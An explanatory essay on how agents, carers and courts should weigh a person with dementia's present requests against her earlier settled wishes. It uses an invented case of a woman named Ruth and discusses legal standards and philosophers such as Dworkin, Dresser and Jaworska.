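# When an Impaired Person's Present Requests Conflict with Their Earlier Settled Wishes

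## What kinds of conflict arise between a present request and an earlier wish?

People with dementia sometimes ask for things they would once have refused. A daughter with authority over the bank account then has to choose between today's instruction and the habits of the previous fifty years. A lawyer, a care-home cook, or an AI system that makes payments for its user may face the same choice. The situation is common and will become more so. Sergeant (2024), in *The problem of value change*, puts the number of people with dementia at 57.4 million in 2019 and expects more than 150 million by 2050. Pressure from another person can produce the same conflict, with or without dementia.

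In an invented example, Ruth has dementia, and some years ago she chose someone to manage her affairs in case she no longer could. A man phones, says he is from her bank and warns her that her savings are at risk. Ruth tells the person managing her affairs to wire him $20,000. Ten years ago she was careful with money and would have hung up. Some weeks later she asks to leave her house to a new carer, although she had always meant it for her children. She also asks for meat at dinner, after a lifetime as a vegetarian.

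### Principals, agents and the standards for deciding

Ruth is the principal, and whoever she authorised to act for her is her agent. Her instruction to wire the money is a present request. Her long habit of guarding her savings reflects an earlier settled wish, which is a considered and lasting preference she held while capable, whether or not she wrote it down.

An agent's authority over money and property often comes from a power of attorney. At common law that authority ended when the principal became incapacitated, just when many people need it most. Legislatures therefore created the durable power of attorney, which continues after the principal loses capacity. Whitton (2007), in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship*, found that it was widely used in every American jurisdiction. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws,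 2006), a model statute for the states, makes a power durable unless the document provides otherwise. The Act covers property and leaves health care to other law. For medical decisions, a person can write an advance directive, which contains instructions given while capable and meant to apply once capacity is lost. Some directives only name a decision-maker; others state what that person should do.

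Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, so it can vary from one decision to another. Ruth may be able to choose her dinner but unable to understand what a $20,000 transfer to a stranger would do to her.

When a person lacks capacity for a decision, her agent can decide by substituted judgment or by best interests. Substituted judgment means deciding as she would have decided if capable. Best interests means deciding by what is good for her now, with her wishes as one consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the orthodox view, on which the agent follows an advance directive if there is one, otherwise uses substituted judgment, and uses best interests only when nobody knows enough about her values. Philosophers use the term precedent autonomy for the claim that a capable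 person's past decisions keep their authority after she loses capacity, even against her later desires.

The law does not follow that ranking everywhere. In England and Wales, anyone who decides under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* for a person who lacks capacity must decide in that person's best interests. Under the American model statute, an agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. The power of attorney cannot remove that duty. The West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* states the duty in almost identical words.

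"Reasonable expectations" is of limited help in a conflict because the phrase doesn't specify whether earlier or present expectations count. Ruth expected her agent to guard her savings for decades, but this morning she expects her agent to send them to the caller. If the caller is a fraudster, her present expectation is probably not reasonable. The requirement of reasonableness helps much less in the case of the house, since it is reasonable to leave property to someone who looks after you. The drafters' official comment links the duty to substituted judgment, which tends to support the earlier wish.

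### Four causes of conflict

A present request can conflict with an earlier wish because the principal has changed her mind in the ordinary way, because she believes something false, because someone is pressuring her, or because disease has altered what she values. The right response plausibly depends on the cause, so an agent has reason to find out which one applies.

The simplest conflict to resolve is an ordinary change of mind. When a person with capacity revises her plans, her latest decision normally governs. English law presumes that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that she lacks it. Similarly, in American law, signing a power of attorney takes nothing away from the principal's authority over her own affairs, as Whitton notes, and the principal can revoke it. Even if relatives ask a court to review what the agent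 has done, a principal who still has the capacity to revoke the power can have their petition dismissed. So if Ruth has capacity to decide about her house, and nobody is pressuring her, the plan she made fifteen years ago does not bind her, despite her diagnosis. The conflict becomes difficult only when there is real doubt about her capacity for the decision or her freedom from pressure.

Ruth's request for the wire transfer most likely rests on a false belief. She still wants to keep her savings safe, and she thinks that wiring the money will do that. In LSE's *Who should make the decisions that affect people with dementia* (2024), the philosopher Anna Mahtani distinguishes missing information from changed desires. For example, someone who has forgotten that she cannot walk is badly placed to decide whether to spend her money on a wheelchair. For many such cases, Mahtani proposes something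 like a visit to the doctor, where the patient provides the preferences and the doctor provides the facts. By this reasoning, an agent who declines to wire the money and explains why is arguably serving the present Ruth as well as the past one.

Mahtani also describes a limit to that remedy. A person with advanced dementia who has no idea what COVID-19 is cannot decide about a booster vaccine, because she lacks the concepts needed to make the decision. Even someone who can understand a correction may not retain it. Many people without dementia believe callers like Ruth's, but they tend to remember the truth once they learn it. Ruth may agree at ten o'clock that the man was a fraud and forget the conversation by noon.

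Undue influence is pressure or manipulation that replaces the principal's will with someone else's. The house raises this worry most sharply. Whitton lists cognitive impairment, isolation, and emotional or physical dependence on the perpetrator among the commonly cited risk factors for financial exploitation. The perpetrator is usually a relative or caregiver, though a lonely victim's new "best friend" is also a familiar case. Ruth's carer fits this description, but an honest carer would fit it equally well, since the job involves dependence and long hours alone together. Whitton's evidence also can't show how probable exploitation is when these risk factors are present, because there was then no national system for tracking how often it happens, and victims often did not report it.

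The same evidence gives some reason to suspect Ruth's children. Most agents under powers of attorney are family members, many of whom expect to inherit, and Whitton treats this as a built-in conflict of interest. If Ruth's agent is her son, he stands to lose a share of a house while judging whether the carer has manipulated her.

Disease can also change what a person cares about. Sergeant uses "value change" for any shift in a person's overall set of values, including cases where no new value appears but one fades or is forgotten and another takes priority. Ruth might still love her children but come to care more about the person who is with her every day as her life becomes confined to the rooms she lives in.

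Some of the clearest evidence that dementia can change a person's tastes, as well as their memory for facts, comes from frontotemporal dementia, a rare form of the disease. Wong, in *Study Suggests Where Sense of Self Resides*, reported on 72 patients whom the neurologist Bruce Miller and his colleagues studied. Seven had undergone a dramatic change of self. One of Miller's patients, an estate agent who used to wear designer clothes and dine in French restaurants, took to cheap clothing and fast food. In six of the seven, the worst degeneration was in the right frontal lobe, which was true of only one of the other 65. Seven cases of a rare illness cannot show how often Alzheimer's disease causes similar changes.

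Such changes often involve food. Sato, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Eating behaviour profiles across the frontotemporal dementia spectrum*, reviewed 58 patients at a Japanese clinic and found altered food preferences in 21 of them (36%). Changes in eating of any kind began on average 2.4 years after the first symptoms, when some of these patients may still have had capacity for many everyday decisions. The 36% figure is broad, because "altered preference" included eating certain foods to excess and rigid eating habits, and the researchers counted mild cases along with severe ones. Still, a new appetite for meat could be a symptom. It does not necessarily reflect a new value, since a person can crave meat and think it wrong to eat it, as some vegetarians without cognitive impairment do.

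### One request, several possible causes

*Exploring ethical dilemmas in dementia* (Tom, 2024), written for the British charity Vegetarian for Life, describes a real case similar to Ruth's dinner. Oscar, a Swedish vegan activist, developed Alzheimer's disease and moved into a care facility. He tasted meatballs by chance, liked them, and from then on refused to eat vegetables. His wife wanted the staff to keep serving him vegan meals. A Swedish ethics committee decided in favour of serving him meat.

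The philosopher Andrea Lavazza, who has written about the case, told Tom that Oscar may have noticed for the first time that his food differed from the other patients', "but we cannot know". Oscar may also have forgotten his convictions. The Alzheimer's Society's *Making sure your diet and choices are respected as you get older* says that some lifelong vegetarians and vegans ask for meat because they no longer remember that they do not eat it. The kitchen staff could not have told whether Oscar had forgotten his rule, abandoned his conviction or simply envied the other patients' food. Lavazza (2018), in *Of Meatballs, Autonomy, and Human Dignity*, therefore argues that handling such cases well requires a better understanding of what is happening in the patient's brain, and of how and when the disease impairs the patient's capacities.

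The request about the house is even more complicated because it could have several causes. Ruth may believe that her children never visit, when they come every Sunday. The carer may have told her this, and would then be influencing her through the false belief. The illness may have weakened old attachments. Or Ruth may have decided, after thinking it over, that her children are comfortably off and the carer is not.

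Some ethicists would distinguish that last possibility most sharply from the illness. Karin Jongsma, whose view Sergeant describes in order to criticise it, separates "losing" a value from "choosing" to change it. An athlete who can no longer run after an accident may decide to stop valuing running and take up other values. Jongsma thinks a person with dementia who stops mentioning an old value has not made such a decision, so the values that remain should not outrank the person's earlier statements.

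Sergeant answers that hardly anyone chooses their values from scratch, since most come from parents, schooling and chance. He imagines Carl, a teacher who nursed his grandmother through dementia and has asked not to receive life-extending care if he ever stops recognising his family. Carl then loses his memories of her in a car crash. When reminded of his old instruction, he tells his doctor that it no longer matters to him. Carl did not choose this change, but his new decision should plainly stand.

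The example shows that an unchosen cause does not by itself disqualify a new preference. It shows less about Ruth, because Carl still has capacity, which is reason enough to follow his wishes wherever his values came from. Sergeant needs a further argument for people who have lost capacity, and it rests on the fact that they can still value things.

### Telling the causes apart

An agent cannot know Ruth's thoughts directly, but can often narrow down the kind of conflict by checking whether she still makes the request after being told the correct facts, and whether she still makes it when the other person is absent.

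For the wire transfer, the agent can tell Ruth that the caller was probably not from the bank, and then ring the bank with her on the number on her card. If she then says not to pay, there is no longer a conflict. At dinner, someone can remind her that she has never eaten meat and see whether she is horrified or shrugs. For the house, the agent can mention the Sunday visits and raise the subject again on another day, when the carer is out.

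| Cause | After someone corrects the facts | When the other person is absent |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Ruth drops the request, though she may forget the correction and ask again | The request continues until someone corrects the belief |
| Undue influence | The request may continue, because the pressure does | The request tends to fade, unless fear or dependence outlasts the visit |
| Values altered by disease | The request continues | The request continues, perhaps unevenly from day to day |
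| Ordinary change of mind | The request continues, often with reasons | The request continues |

Any of these expectations can fail. If a request disappears overnight, Ruth may have forgotten it, so its disappearance isn't evidence of whether she was pressured. She may still believe on Thursday a lie that the carer told her on Monday, even with the carer fifty miles away, and an agent who tries only the second question will miss this. The person asking can also exert pressure. A son who says "you don't really want to give her the house, do you?" is pushing her towards an answer, and somebody with nothing to gain would get a more trustworthy one. These checks also take time. Dinner can wait for a short conversation and a will can usually wait for several, but a wire transfer may be impossible to recover once sent.

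Asking the two questions also won't distinguish a change of values caused by disease from an ordinary change of mind. Suppose Ruth is told that her children visit every Sunday and agrees that they do. A month later, with nobody influencing her, she asks again to leave her house to the carer. We still need to establish whether she has capacity to make that decision. If she does, she can leave the house to the carer, subject to the legal tests for wills. If she doesn't, she is still sincerely asking for something she would once have refused. She has already been told the facts and is under nobody's influence, so correcting her or sending the carer out of the room won't resolve the conflict.

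## Why might the earlier wish govern?

The best-known argument for following Ruth's earlier wish when she lacks capacity and still makes her request after being corrected comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He published a first version in 1986 and a fuller one in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993).

The book's central example is based on a real patient, Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student and described in a 1991 essay. According to Carter's *Advance Directives* (2022), Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo, while still capable, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she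 now caught pneumonia, should her doctors give her antibiotics?

Firlik's portrait of Margo may be too rosy. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* points out that he leaves out the early stages of her illness, which often bring confusion and anxiety. But Dworkin's example works only if Margo is happy. If she were miserable, her directive and her present comfort might well favor the same decision, leaving little to argue about. Dworkin gives two separate arguments that the directive should prevail even though she is happy, one based on respect for her choices and the other on what is good for her.

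### Why respect people's choices at all?

We usually let adults make decisions that seem bad for them. On what Dworkin calls the evidentiary view, we do so because each person generally knows her own interests best. This view gives little authority to someone with serious dementia, whose carers probably know her interests better than she does. It also gives little to her earlier self because, as Dworkin (1986) concedes in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, people are not the best judges of what would be good for them in circumstances they have never experienced, when their desires will have changed.

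Dworkin rejects the evidentiary view because we also respect choices that the chooser doesn't think are in her interests. Many smokers believe they would be better off if they quit. A patient may refuse treatment he knows he needs so that someone else can have it. We let these people decide for themselves, so the reason can't be that they are good judges of their own welfare.

Dworkin prefers the integrity view, on which autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. They don't have to do this well, and he accepts that some will largely waste the opportunity. But people do need a general ability to see particular decisions in the context of a whole life.

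Dworkin judges this ability overall, unlike capacity. On his view, someone with mild dementia whose choices are fairly stable and fairly continuous with her earlier life still has the right to make decisions that are bad for her, but someone whose demands constantly contradict each other has lost it. He adds that a person may "perhaps" lose it if her choices depart radically from her previous values. That suggestion seems dangerous. If Ruth's request for meat is the evidence that she can no longer direct her life, her earlier wish wins simply because she has departed from it. An agent applying Dworkin's test should look for evidence of lost ability that is independent of the request.

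When a person has really lost the ability to direct her own life, the integrity view supports her earlier decision. In leaving instructions for her own dementia, she judged what kind of life she wanted to have led, and the integrity view protects such judgments. Dworkin therefore accepts precedent autonomy, provided she did not change her mind while she was still in charge of her life.

Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who has formally refused blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man begs while in his right mind, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood. But if the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, and he would be appalled to learn of the transfusion once he recovered, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy. The man wants the blood in both versions, so a present desire can't be enough to cancel a past decision.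 The person must also still have the ability to reverse it.

One could reply that his later regret explains the difference. To answer this, Dworkin imagines that the man is sane when he pleads for blood but will certainly regret it tomorrow. We would still give it to him, so expected regret is not sufficient reason to refuse. But this doesn't show that regret is unnecessary, which matters because Margo will never recover and be appalled by her treatment. Testing whether regret is necessary would require a patient who is permanently impaired and glad of the treatment, and that is the case in dispute. The example therefore supports Dworkin's view of temporary derangement better than his view of dementia.

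Dworkin admits that his argument has "austere consequences", since it counts against treating a patient who pleads to live. He allows that carers may find it inhumane to withhold treatment, or have other good reasons to provide it. He insists only that treating the patient goes against the patient's autonomy.

The argument also applies only to people who made an actual decision that contemplated the circumstances they are now in, and Dworkin says most people with dementia have not. It isn't enough that refusing treatment would fit a person's former habits, because autonomy lets people construct their own lives and does not let others construct the ones they find most consistent. One of his examples of such a decision is a man's direction that his property go to charity, and not towards his care, if he becomes permanently demented. Ruth's decades of caution with her savings do not amount to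 a decision of that kind.

### What is good for a whole life

Dworkin's other argument is about Margo's interests, which he divides into two kinds. Experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal or avoiding boredom, concern how life feels from the inside. Critical interests concern what a person judges to make her life good as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who cares about preserving his wooden boat. Preserving it can serve his interests even after he dies, when he can no longer enjoy it. By contrast, there is no point in giving an adult dolls because she wanted to play with them at six.

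Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, reconstructs how Dworkin argues from this distinction to the conclusion that death would be good for Margo. Dworkin assumes that critical interests matter more than experiential ones, and that satisfying a critical interest can benefit someone who never feels the benefit. He also thinks that Margo can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, so the opinion in her directive is the only one she has. He judges her life as one might judge a play, which a bad last scene can spoil. On this view, if Margo thought that years of dementia would spoil her life, then preventing them is good for her, even though she is enjoying them.

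Many readers, including Hawkins, will find this argument from the shape of a life harder to accept than the argument from autonomy. Hawkins describes Rupina, who knew when she wrote her directive that some people with dementia are content, but did not want her life to end with a demented phase. Rupina is now happy most of the time and afraid of dying. Hawkins thinks antibiotics are plainly best for her, because improving the shape of a life does not by itself benefit the person who lives it. But Hawkins takes no position on whether doctors should follow the directive and withhold antibiotics, since respect for Rupina's autonomy might require this even if it is worse for her.

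So someone can reject Dworkin's claim about Margo's interests and keep his claim about her autonomy. The autonomy argument also requires evidence of an earlier decision, while the interests argument can rest on convictions that Margo never turned into instructions.

Carter argues that both arguments depend on the value of a life with overall integrity, and doubts that everyone can or should pursue such a life. At eighteen, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a musical career. Carter later gave up that belief, partly because Carter had become able to tell that the music was bad. If integrity requires loyalty to an early plan, ordinary growth counts against it. But if it requires only that one can trace how a character developed, Margo's contentment may be one more development. Dworkin could answer that Carter revised the plan while able to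 judge it and Margo did not. That seems right about autonomy, but it doesn't show that a consistent life is better for the person living it.

### McMahan: two unequal parts of a life

The philosopher Jeff McMahan reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the value of a single continuous whole, and he stresses how much dementia breaks the continuity. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan (2002) argues that "prudential unity relations" give us reason to care about our own futures in the special way we do. These relations include the continuity of the brain's structure and functions and of the mental life they support, and they become very weak in late dementia. McMahan infers that a newly diagnosed person should dread pain in the final stages less than she would dread the same pain if her mind were going to stay intact. She should still dread the dementia itself intensely, because it will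 take away most of what she has to look forward to.

McMahan's example is a woman with very early Alzheimer's disease who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work. She thinks that living on with dementia would be horribly degrading and worse than ceasing to exist, and she leaves a directive accordingly. She later becomes a contented patient, and McMahan sees a conflict between two barely connected parts of her life. He sides with the earlier part because it was far longer, was rational and autonomous, and had a strong unity.

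Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, objects that McMahan's premises undermine his conclusion. If the patient is only weakly connected to the woman who signed the directive, the directive should have only weak authority over the patient. The objection is strong. McMahan can reply that he is comparing the interests of two parts of a life, which doesn't require one to have authority over the other, but then the result depends on how much each part has at stake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he reaches his verdict partly by assuming that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in continuing to live. Without that assumption, the earlier part's interests might be outweighed.

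For the same reason, his approach adapts more easily than Dworkin's to small decisions. An agent following it would ask how much the earlier Ruth cared about something and how much the present Ruth would lose by going without it.

### Davis: ranking a past preference above a later one

Someone who accepts all this might still wonder why honouring a preference that a person no longer holds respects *her*. John Davis takes up this question in *The Concept of Precedent Autonomy* (2002). We respect a capable patient's preference about treatment because it is what she wants. It is less obvious that a preference is still hers if she formed it years ago and can no longer understand it.

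In later work Davis answers with the idea of a resolution preference, a judgment about which of two conflicting preferences to follow, made by someone aware of both. A person can make this judgment while holding one preference and only foreseeing the other. For example, at sixty Ruth might have said, "If I get dementia I may start wanting meat. Don't give it to me, even if I ask." She would then have considered the later craving and ranked her principle above it. At eighty she wants meat but has no view about how that desire compares with her old principle. Davis thinks the resolution preference expresses what Ruth wants all things considered, so respecting her autonomy means following it.

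This improves on saying that the earlier preference was more thoughtful, because it uses Ruth's own ranking and not an outsider's. But it has two limits. First, Ruth can only rank a conflict she foresees, and most people never consider what should happen if they change in some particular way. Second, a ranking is also a preference, which she could abandon like any other. Suppose a carer reminds Ruth of her old instruction and she says, "I know, but that was then, and I'd rather have the chicken." She has made a new ranking if she understands what she is saying, but not if she is only being agreeable to the carer, and it may be very hard to tell which is happening.

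### Four versions of the "then-self versus now-self" objection

The sharpest conflicts arise over food and drink in advanced dementia. In *New VSED Advance Directive* (VSED stands for voluntarily stopping eating and drinking), Pope, Brodoff and colleagues (2025) present a form for people who want carers to stop helping them eat and drink at that stage. They expect some patients to later reach for a cup or open their mouths for a spoon.

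Cindy, a palliative care doctor with early-onset Alzheimer's disease, chose in 2022 to die while she still had capacity, giving up "a few good days to avoid bad years". Pope and colleagues argue that people like her would have less reason to die so early if they trusted others to follow a directive later. This is a practical reason to honour earlier wishes, whatever one thinks of integrity or critical interests. Similarly, a woman who expects her agent to give in to any confused request might sign her savings over to relatives while she still needs the money.

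The objection is that the person who signed the form should not control the person who now wants to drink. Pope and colleagues divide this objection into four claims and answer each.

Defenders of the earlier wish argue that a person in advanced dementia cannot revoke a directive, because revoking something requires understanding both what it is and that one is revoking it. This seems correct about decisions, though the standard may differ between bodies and property. Sun (2025) argues in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* that people can always revoke consent to the use of their bodies, because such consent exists partly to protect bodily integrity, and thinks different norms probably govern property. If so, a confused person's refusal of a nurse's care might count for more than their agreement to a bank transaction.

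Pope and colleagues argue that a patient's wanting a drink does not amount to changing her mind about her directive, because that would require a new belief or attitude about surviving into advanced dementia. This argument is convincing for patients who no longer have any view of their situation. It is weaker earlier in the illness, when someone like Rupina can say that she is afraid of dying.

One objection to following the earlier wish is that the patient is now a different person. Pope and colleagues respond by imagining Charles, who has almost nothing left of his old personality. If being the same person required psychological similarity, Charles at sixty would not be the person he was at three, and his family would have to hold two memorials. They hold only one, and they visit him in the nursing home because he is still their Uncle Charles. The comparison with childhood is incomplete,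 since a defender of the psychological view can say that a chain of day-to-day connections links the child to the man. McMahan describes a version of that view on which dementia eventually breaks the chain, but he rejects it and thinks the same individual survives as long as the brain can support consciousness. Dworkin acknowledges that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if identity did not survive dementia. Property gives another reason to doubt that dementia creates a new person. If somebody new had replaced Ruth, the savings and the house would belong to a woman who no longer existed, and the new woman would have no right to give them to anyone.

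Pope and colleagues answer the objection that a patient's present desires should count for as much as her past values. They don't go as far as Dworkin, who holds that critical interests always outweigh experiential ones. They say that a choice made after long thought matters more to respecting someone as a person than a momentary desire to eat or drink. The patient is also still the person who wrote the directive, so treating her as she is now includes treating her as someone who has a directive.

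If these replies succeed, the patient can't cancel the directive by reaching for a cup, but their thirst may still matter. A request can matter both as a decision and because of how the person will feel if others ignore it. Dworkin himself says that people who have lost the right to autonomy are still entitled to have others act in their best interests, and that their preferences may help determine what those interests are. He also notes that some become so agitated when thwarted that opposing them does more harm than good.

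Pope and colleagues accommodate this with an option called minimal comfort feeding, in which carers give only enough food and drink to prevent discomfort from hunger or thirst. Patients on ordinary comfort feeding often live for many months or even years, compared with weeks or a few months on the minimal version. The person completing the form chooses in advance whether, if she later seems to want food, carers should give minimal comfort feeding or withhold all food and drink.

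Minimal comfort feeding greatly reduces the conflict between the two selves, because it relieves the distress that gives the desire to eat its strongest claim while leaving most of the earlier decision in force. They say it "literally avoids" the conflict, which is too strong. A patient may keep opening her mouth after her hunger has gone because she likes the taste of custard, and the carer still has to stop feeding her. Agents could do something similar with money, by letting Ruth spend or give away a modest sum as she pleases while leaving her savings where they are.

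### Do people misjudge life with dementia?

A healthy person who writes a directive has never lived with dementia. Carter, following the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, objects that Margo therefore could not have known beforehand what it would be like. She may have expected misery, but she ended up enjoying painting and a mystery novel.

Pope and colleagues accept that stigma and misleading assumptions about dementia are common, but reply that people who write such an unusual directive often do so because they have watched someone live through the late stages. Cindy, for example, had treated patients with dementia and had lost both parents to it. This is a good answer in her case, but it doesn't cover someone who ticks a box in a lawyer's office, and even Cindy had seen dementia only in other people.

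The integrity view suggests a better reply, that a directive need not be a prediction about feelings. Rupina refused treatment even though she expected that she might be content, so her contentment gives us no reason to think she made a mistake. But if Margo refused treatment because she expected to suffer, her happiness removes the reason for her refusal, and following the refusal would serve her earlier values badly. Carter recommends that people discuss and record the reasons for their instructions. A single sentence might be enough, such as "I want this even if I seem happy." Without a recorded reason, the agent has to guess whether the refusal depended on an expectation of suffering.

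### Ruth's dinner

Ruth may well have the capacity to choose her own dinner, and if she does, she can have the meat. The arguments for her earlier wish apply only if she has lost that capacity. On Dworkin's test, they apply only if she can no longer direct her life in general.

If she has, Dworkin's argument from autonomy still gives the cook no reason to refuse her. Precedent autonomy requires an earlier decision, and Ruth never decided what should happen if she developed dementia and asked for meat. A lifetime of vegetarian meals is good evidence of what she valued, but it is not such a decision. Davis's approach doesn't help either, because Ruth never ranked her principle above a future craving.

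That leaves her critical interests, which depend on why she was a vegetarian. If she disliked the taste of meat, that reason has gone. If she was watching her cholesterol, whether it still matters is a question for her doctor. But if she thought it wrong to kill animals for food, she had a critical interest in not taking part, and on Dworkin's view she still has it. How much a few dinners would damage such a life is debatable. Eating chicken without remembering the principle does not undo sixty years of keeping to it. On the other hand, Ruth would lose far less by being refused chicken than Margo would by being refused antibiotics. If the kitchen can make a vegetarian meal that Ruth enjoys just as much, it should offer that first, since she would lose almost nothing.

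The harder case is a resident like Oscar, the Swedish activist who refused vegetables once he had tasted meatballs. If Ruth refused everything but meat and became hungry or upset, her unwritten conviction would be a weak reason to keep meat from her. It would be a much stronger reason if she had written at sixty that nobody should serve her meat even if she begged for it. The cook would then have a decision to follow that Ruth had made with this situation in mind. Even so, her hunger would still be a reason to feed her.

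## Why might the present request govern?

If the cook refuses to serve Ruth meat and she goes to bed hungry, the Ruth of today feels the hunger, not the woman who gave up meat decades ago. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser thinks that decisions for people with dementia should give great weight to facts like this. Dworkin had argued that a directive should be followed even when the patient is happy. Dresser (1995) replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death.

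### Dresser: interests belong to the person who is here now

Dresser's main claim is that a person's interests depend on what that person can now feel, understand and care about. In a 1986 article quoted in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024), she accepts that dignity and privacy arguably matter to the well-being of an ordinary competent adult, but calls it "nonsense" to say that they affect the well-being of many patients whose minds are severely impaired.

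Franklin-Hall gives the example of Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and is reasonably content in a care home. He walks around the common areas half-dressed, and the staff leave him alone because he doesn't seem to mind. This disturbs his children, because he used to think privacy was essential to a dignified life. On Dresser's view, if he really can't care about privacy any more, he loses nothing by going without it.

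Dresser also doubts that most people ever had the kind of life plan Dworkin wants to protect. Carter reports her view that many of us take life one day at a time, and that no clear line separates our critical projects from the things we simply enjoy. In a lecture described in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Dresser*, she also said that most people never make a living will, and that those who do often write brief and unspecific ones.

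In the same lecture she pointed out weaknesses in the usual substitutes for a directive. Substituted judgment makes it easy for relatives to decide by their own values and attribute those values to the patient. A standard based on what most reasonable people would choose reflects the values of healthy people, who may care far more about dignity than someone with moderate dementia does. She wanted families to have the power to decide, within limits, and the patient's welfare to remain central.

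Dresser was writing about medical care, but applied to money, her argument supports protecting Ruth's present interests, which may conflict with her present request. Ruth's savings pay for her care, so wiring $20,000 to a fraudster would hurt her now, even though she asked for the transfer this morning. Changing her will would do little for her now, because it takes effect only after her death. She would have the pleasure of promising someone a house, and perhaps some extra kindness from a carer who expects to inherit. So the argument gives an agent a strong reason to refuse the transfer and only a slight reason to help with the will.

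Gifts during life can matter more to the giver. Franklin-Hall describes Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and has been joyfully giving family heirlooms to neighbours and friends. She used to care a lot about keeping them in the family. When her daughter Claire reminds her of this, she tends to make a joke and change the subject. If only Ms. Bell's present interests count, Claire should let her carry on, as long as Ms. Bell isn't giving away anything she needs.

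Critics of Dresser reply that something can harm a person who never notices it. In an example from Thomas Nagel, a man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back while treating him kindly to his face. Most people would say this is bad for him. Dresser could agree, because the man still cares about what he is losing and would be hurt if he found out. Mr. Amato, by contrast, knows he is half-dressed and doesn't care. Jennifer Hawkins defends the related principle that something benefits a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she knew about it.

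Franklin-Hall tests Hawkins's principle with a story about Jay, who abandoned his family twenty-five years ago and has written to his daughter to apologise. She leaves him a voicemail saying that she forgives him. He hears it, but he is so ill that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. The principle implies that her forgiveness did him no good. Franklin-Hall thinks we should consider how Jay would have responded if he had felt better, because his illness had stopped him from being fully himself. If so, a person's authentic outlook matters rather than her mood on the day. Franklin-Hall thinks it is "but a short step" from there to counting values that a person with dementia has lost but never rejected.

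The step looks longer than that. Jay's love for his daughter was presumably still there beneath the illness, and a good night's sleep might have brought it back, but sleep won't restore Mr. Amato's concern for privacy. Franklin-Hall has a more persuasive case, in which someone destroys the manuscript of a man's last book after dementia has made him unable to remember or appreciate it. Many people will feel that this harms the author as well as his readers. Anyone who feels this should reject the claim that an interest always disappears with the ability to care about it.

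Dresser's point about life plans weakens Dworkin's argument more than the general case for following earlier wishes, because a value can have authority without being about a whole life. Franklin-Hall thinks a value's authority depends on how much thought the person gave it, and that someone may have only idle notions about the good life but firm views on more immediate matters. Ruth, for example, may never have considered her life as a whole but still have thought hard about whether to eat animals.

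### Jaworska: valuing something is more than wanting it

Dresser's argument supports Ruth's claim to comfort, but only a weak claim to have others do as she says. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska defends a stronger claim. She rejects Dworkin's premises that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. In her view, many of them still have values, which deserve the same respect as anyone else's.

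Her argument depends on distinguishing valuing something from merely desiring it. Carter summarises her three marks of valuing. People who value something think they are right to do so. Their sense of their own worth depends partly on living up to it, so they may feel proud when they succeed and ashamed when they fail. They also think it matters even if they won't experience the result. A craving for ice cream has none of these marks. People who value something can usually give some reason for it, but they don't need a view about their life as a whole.

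Jaworska gives the example, retold by Sergeant, of a woman who no longer knows what day it is, retains nothing new and gets lost on the way to the bathroom. Yet she offers to take part in research, saying she has a duty to "help her fellow man". Dworkin's test would exclude her if she could no longer think about her life as a whole, but her sense of duty to others makes it hard to deny that she holds a value.

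In another of her cases, the earlier wish is to live and the present one is to die. Mr. O'Connor was deeply religious and thought it completely unacceptable to take his own life or to withhold life-saving treatment. Alzheimer's disease weakened his ability to do complex reasoning, and most of his religious beliefs gradually faded. Now, grieving for his wife, he says he is ready to die. Readers who side with the present Margo because she is enjoying herself may hesitate to side with the present Mr. O'Connor. If they hesitate, they may be relying more on the value of a happy life than on the idea that present values should govern.

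Jaworska accepts that people like this often cannot work out how to put their values into practice. She thinks that autonomy consists first of all in having values and convictions, and that other people can help carry them out. If Ruth still values keeping her savings safe, an agent who refuses her request to wire the money is acting on her present values. But her present values might support her request about the house. Suppose she says, "She sits up with me at night, and it would be wrong to leave her with nothing." That sounds like a value, and on Jaworska's view an agent should take it as seriously as the plan Ruth made fifteen years ago.

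The three marks show what kind of attitude Ruth has, but not where it came from. A carer could produce a conviction with all three by telling Ruth for months that her children had abandoned her. Franklin-Hall mentions freedom from manipulation as a possible further condition, and an agent making decisions about property can hardly omit it.

Some critics think Jaworska overestimates the abilities of people with dementia. Karin Jongsma and her colleagues distinguish preferences, which rest on values developed over time, from wishes, which come and go. They think people with dementia can have wishes but probably can't value things. Sergeant replies with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account, on which valuing something means believing it is valuable, treating it as a reason for action, and feeling a range of emotions about it that one thinks appropriate. The research volunteer could probably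 do all of this despite her poor memory.

Sergeant thinks even Margo qualifies, because she regularly pursues the things she enjoys. That seems generous, since she might paint the same picture every day out of habit. But Jaworska herself later replaced valuing with the weaker requirement of caring, which is a sustained pattern of attention and emotion towards something that matters to the person. Caring doesn't require judging that the thing is good. Margo's painting might well meet that standard.

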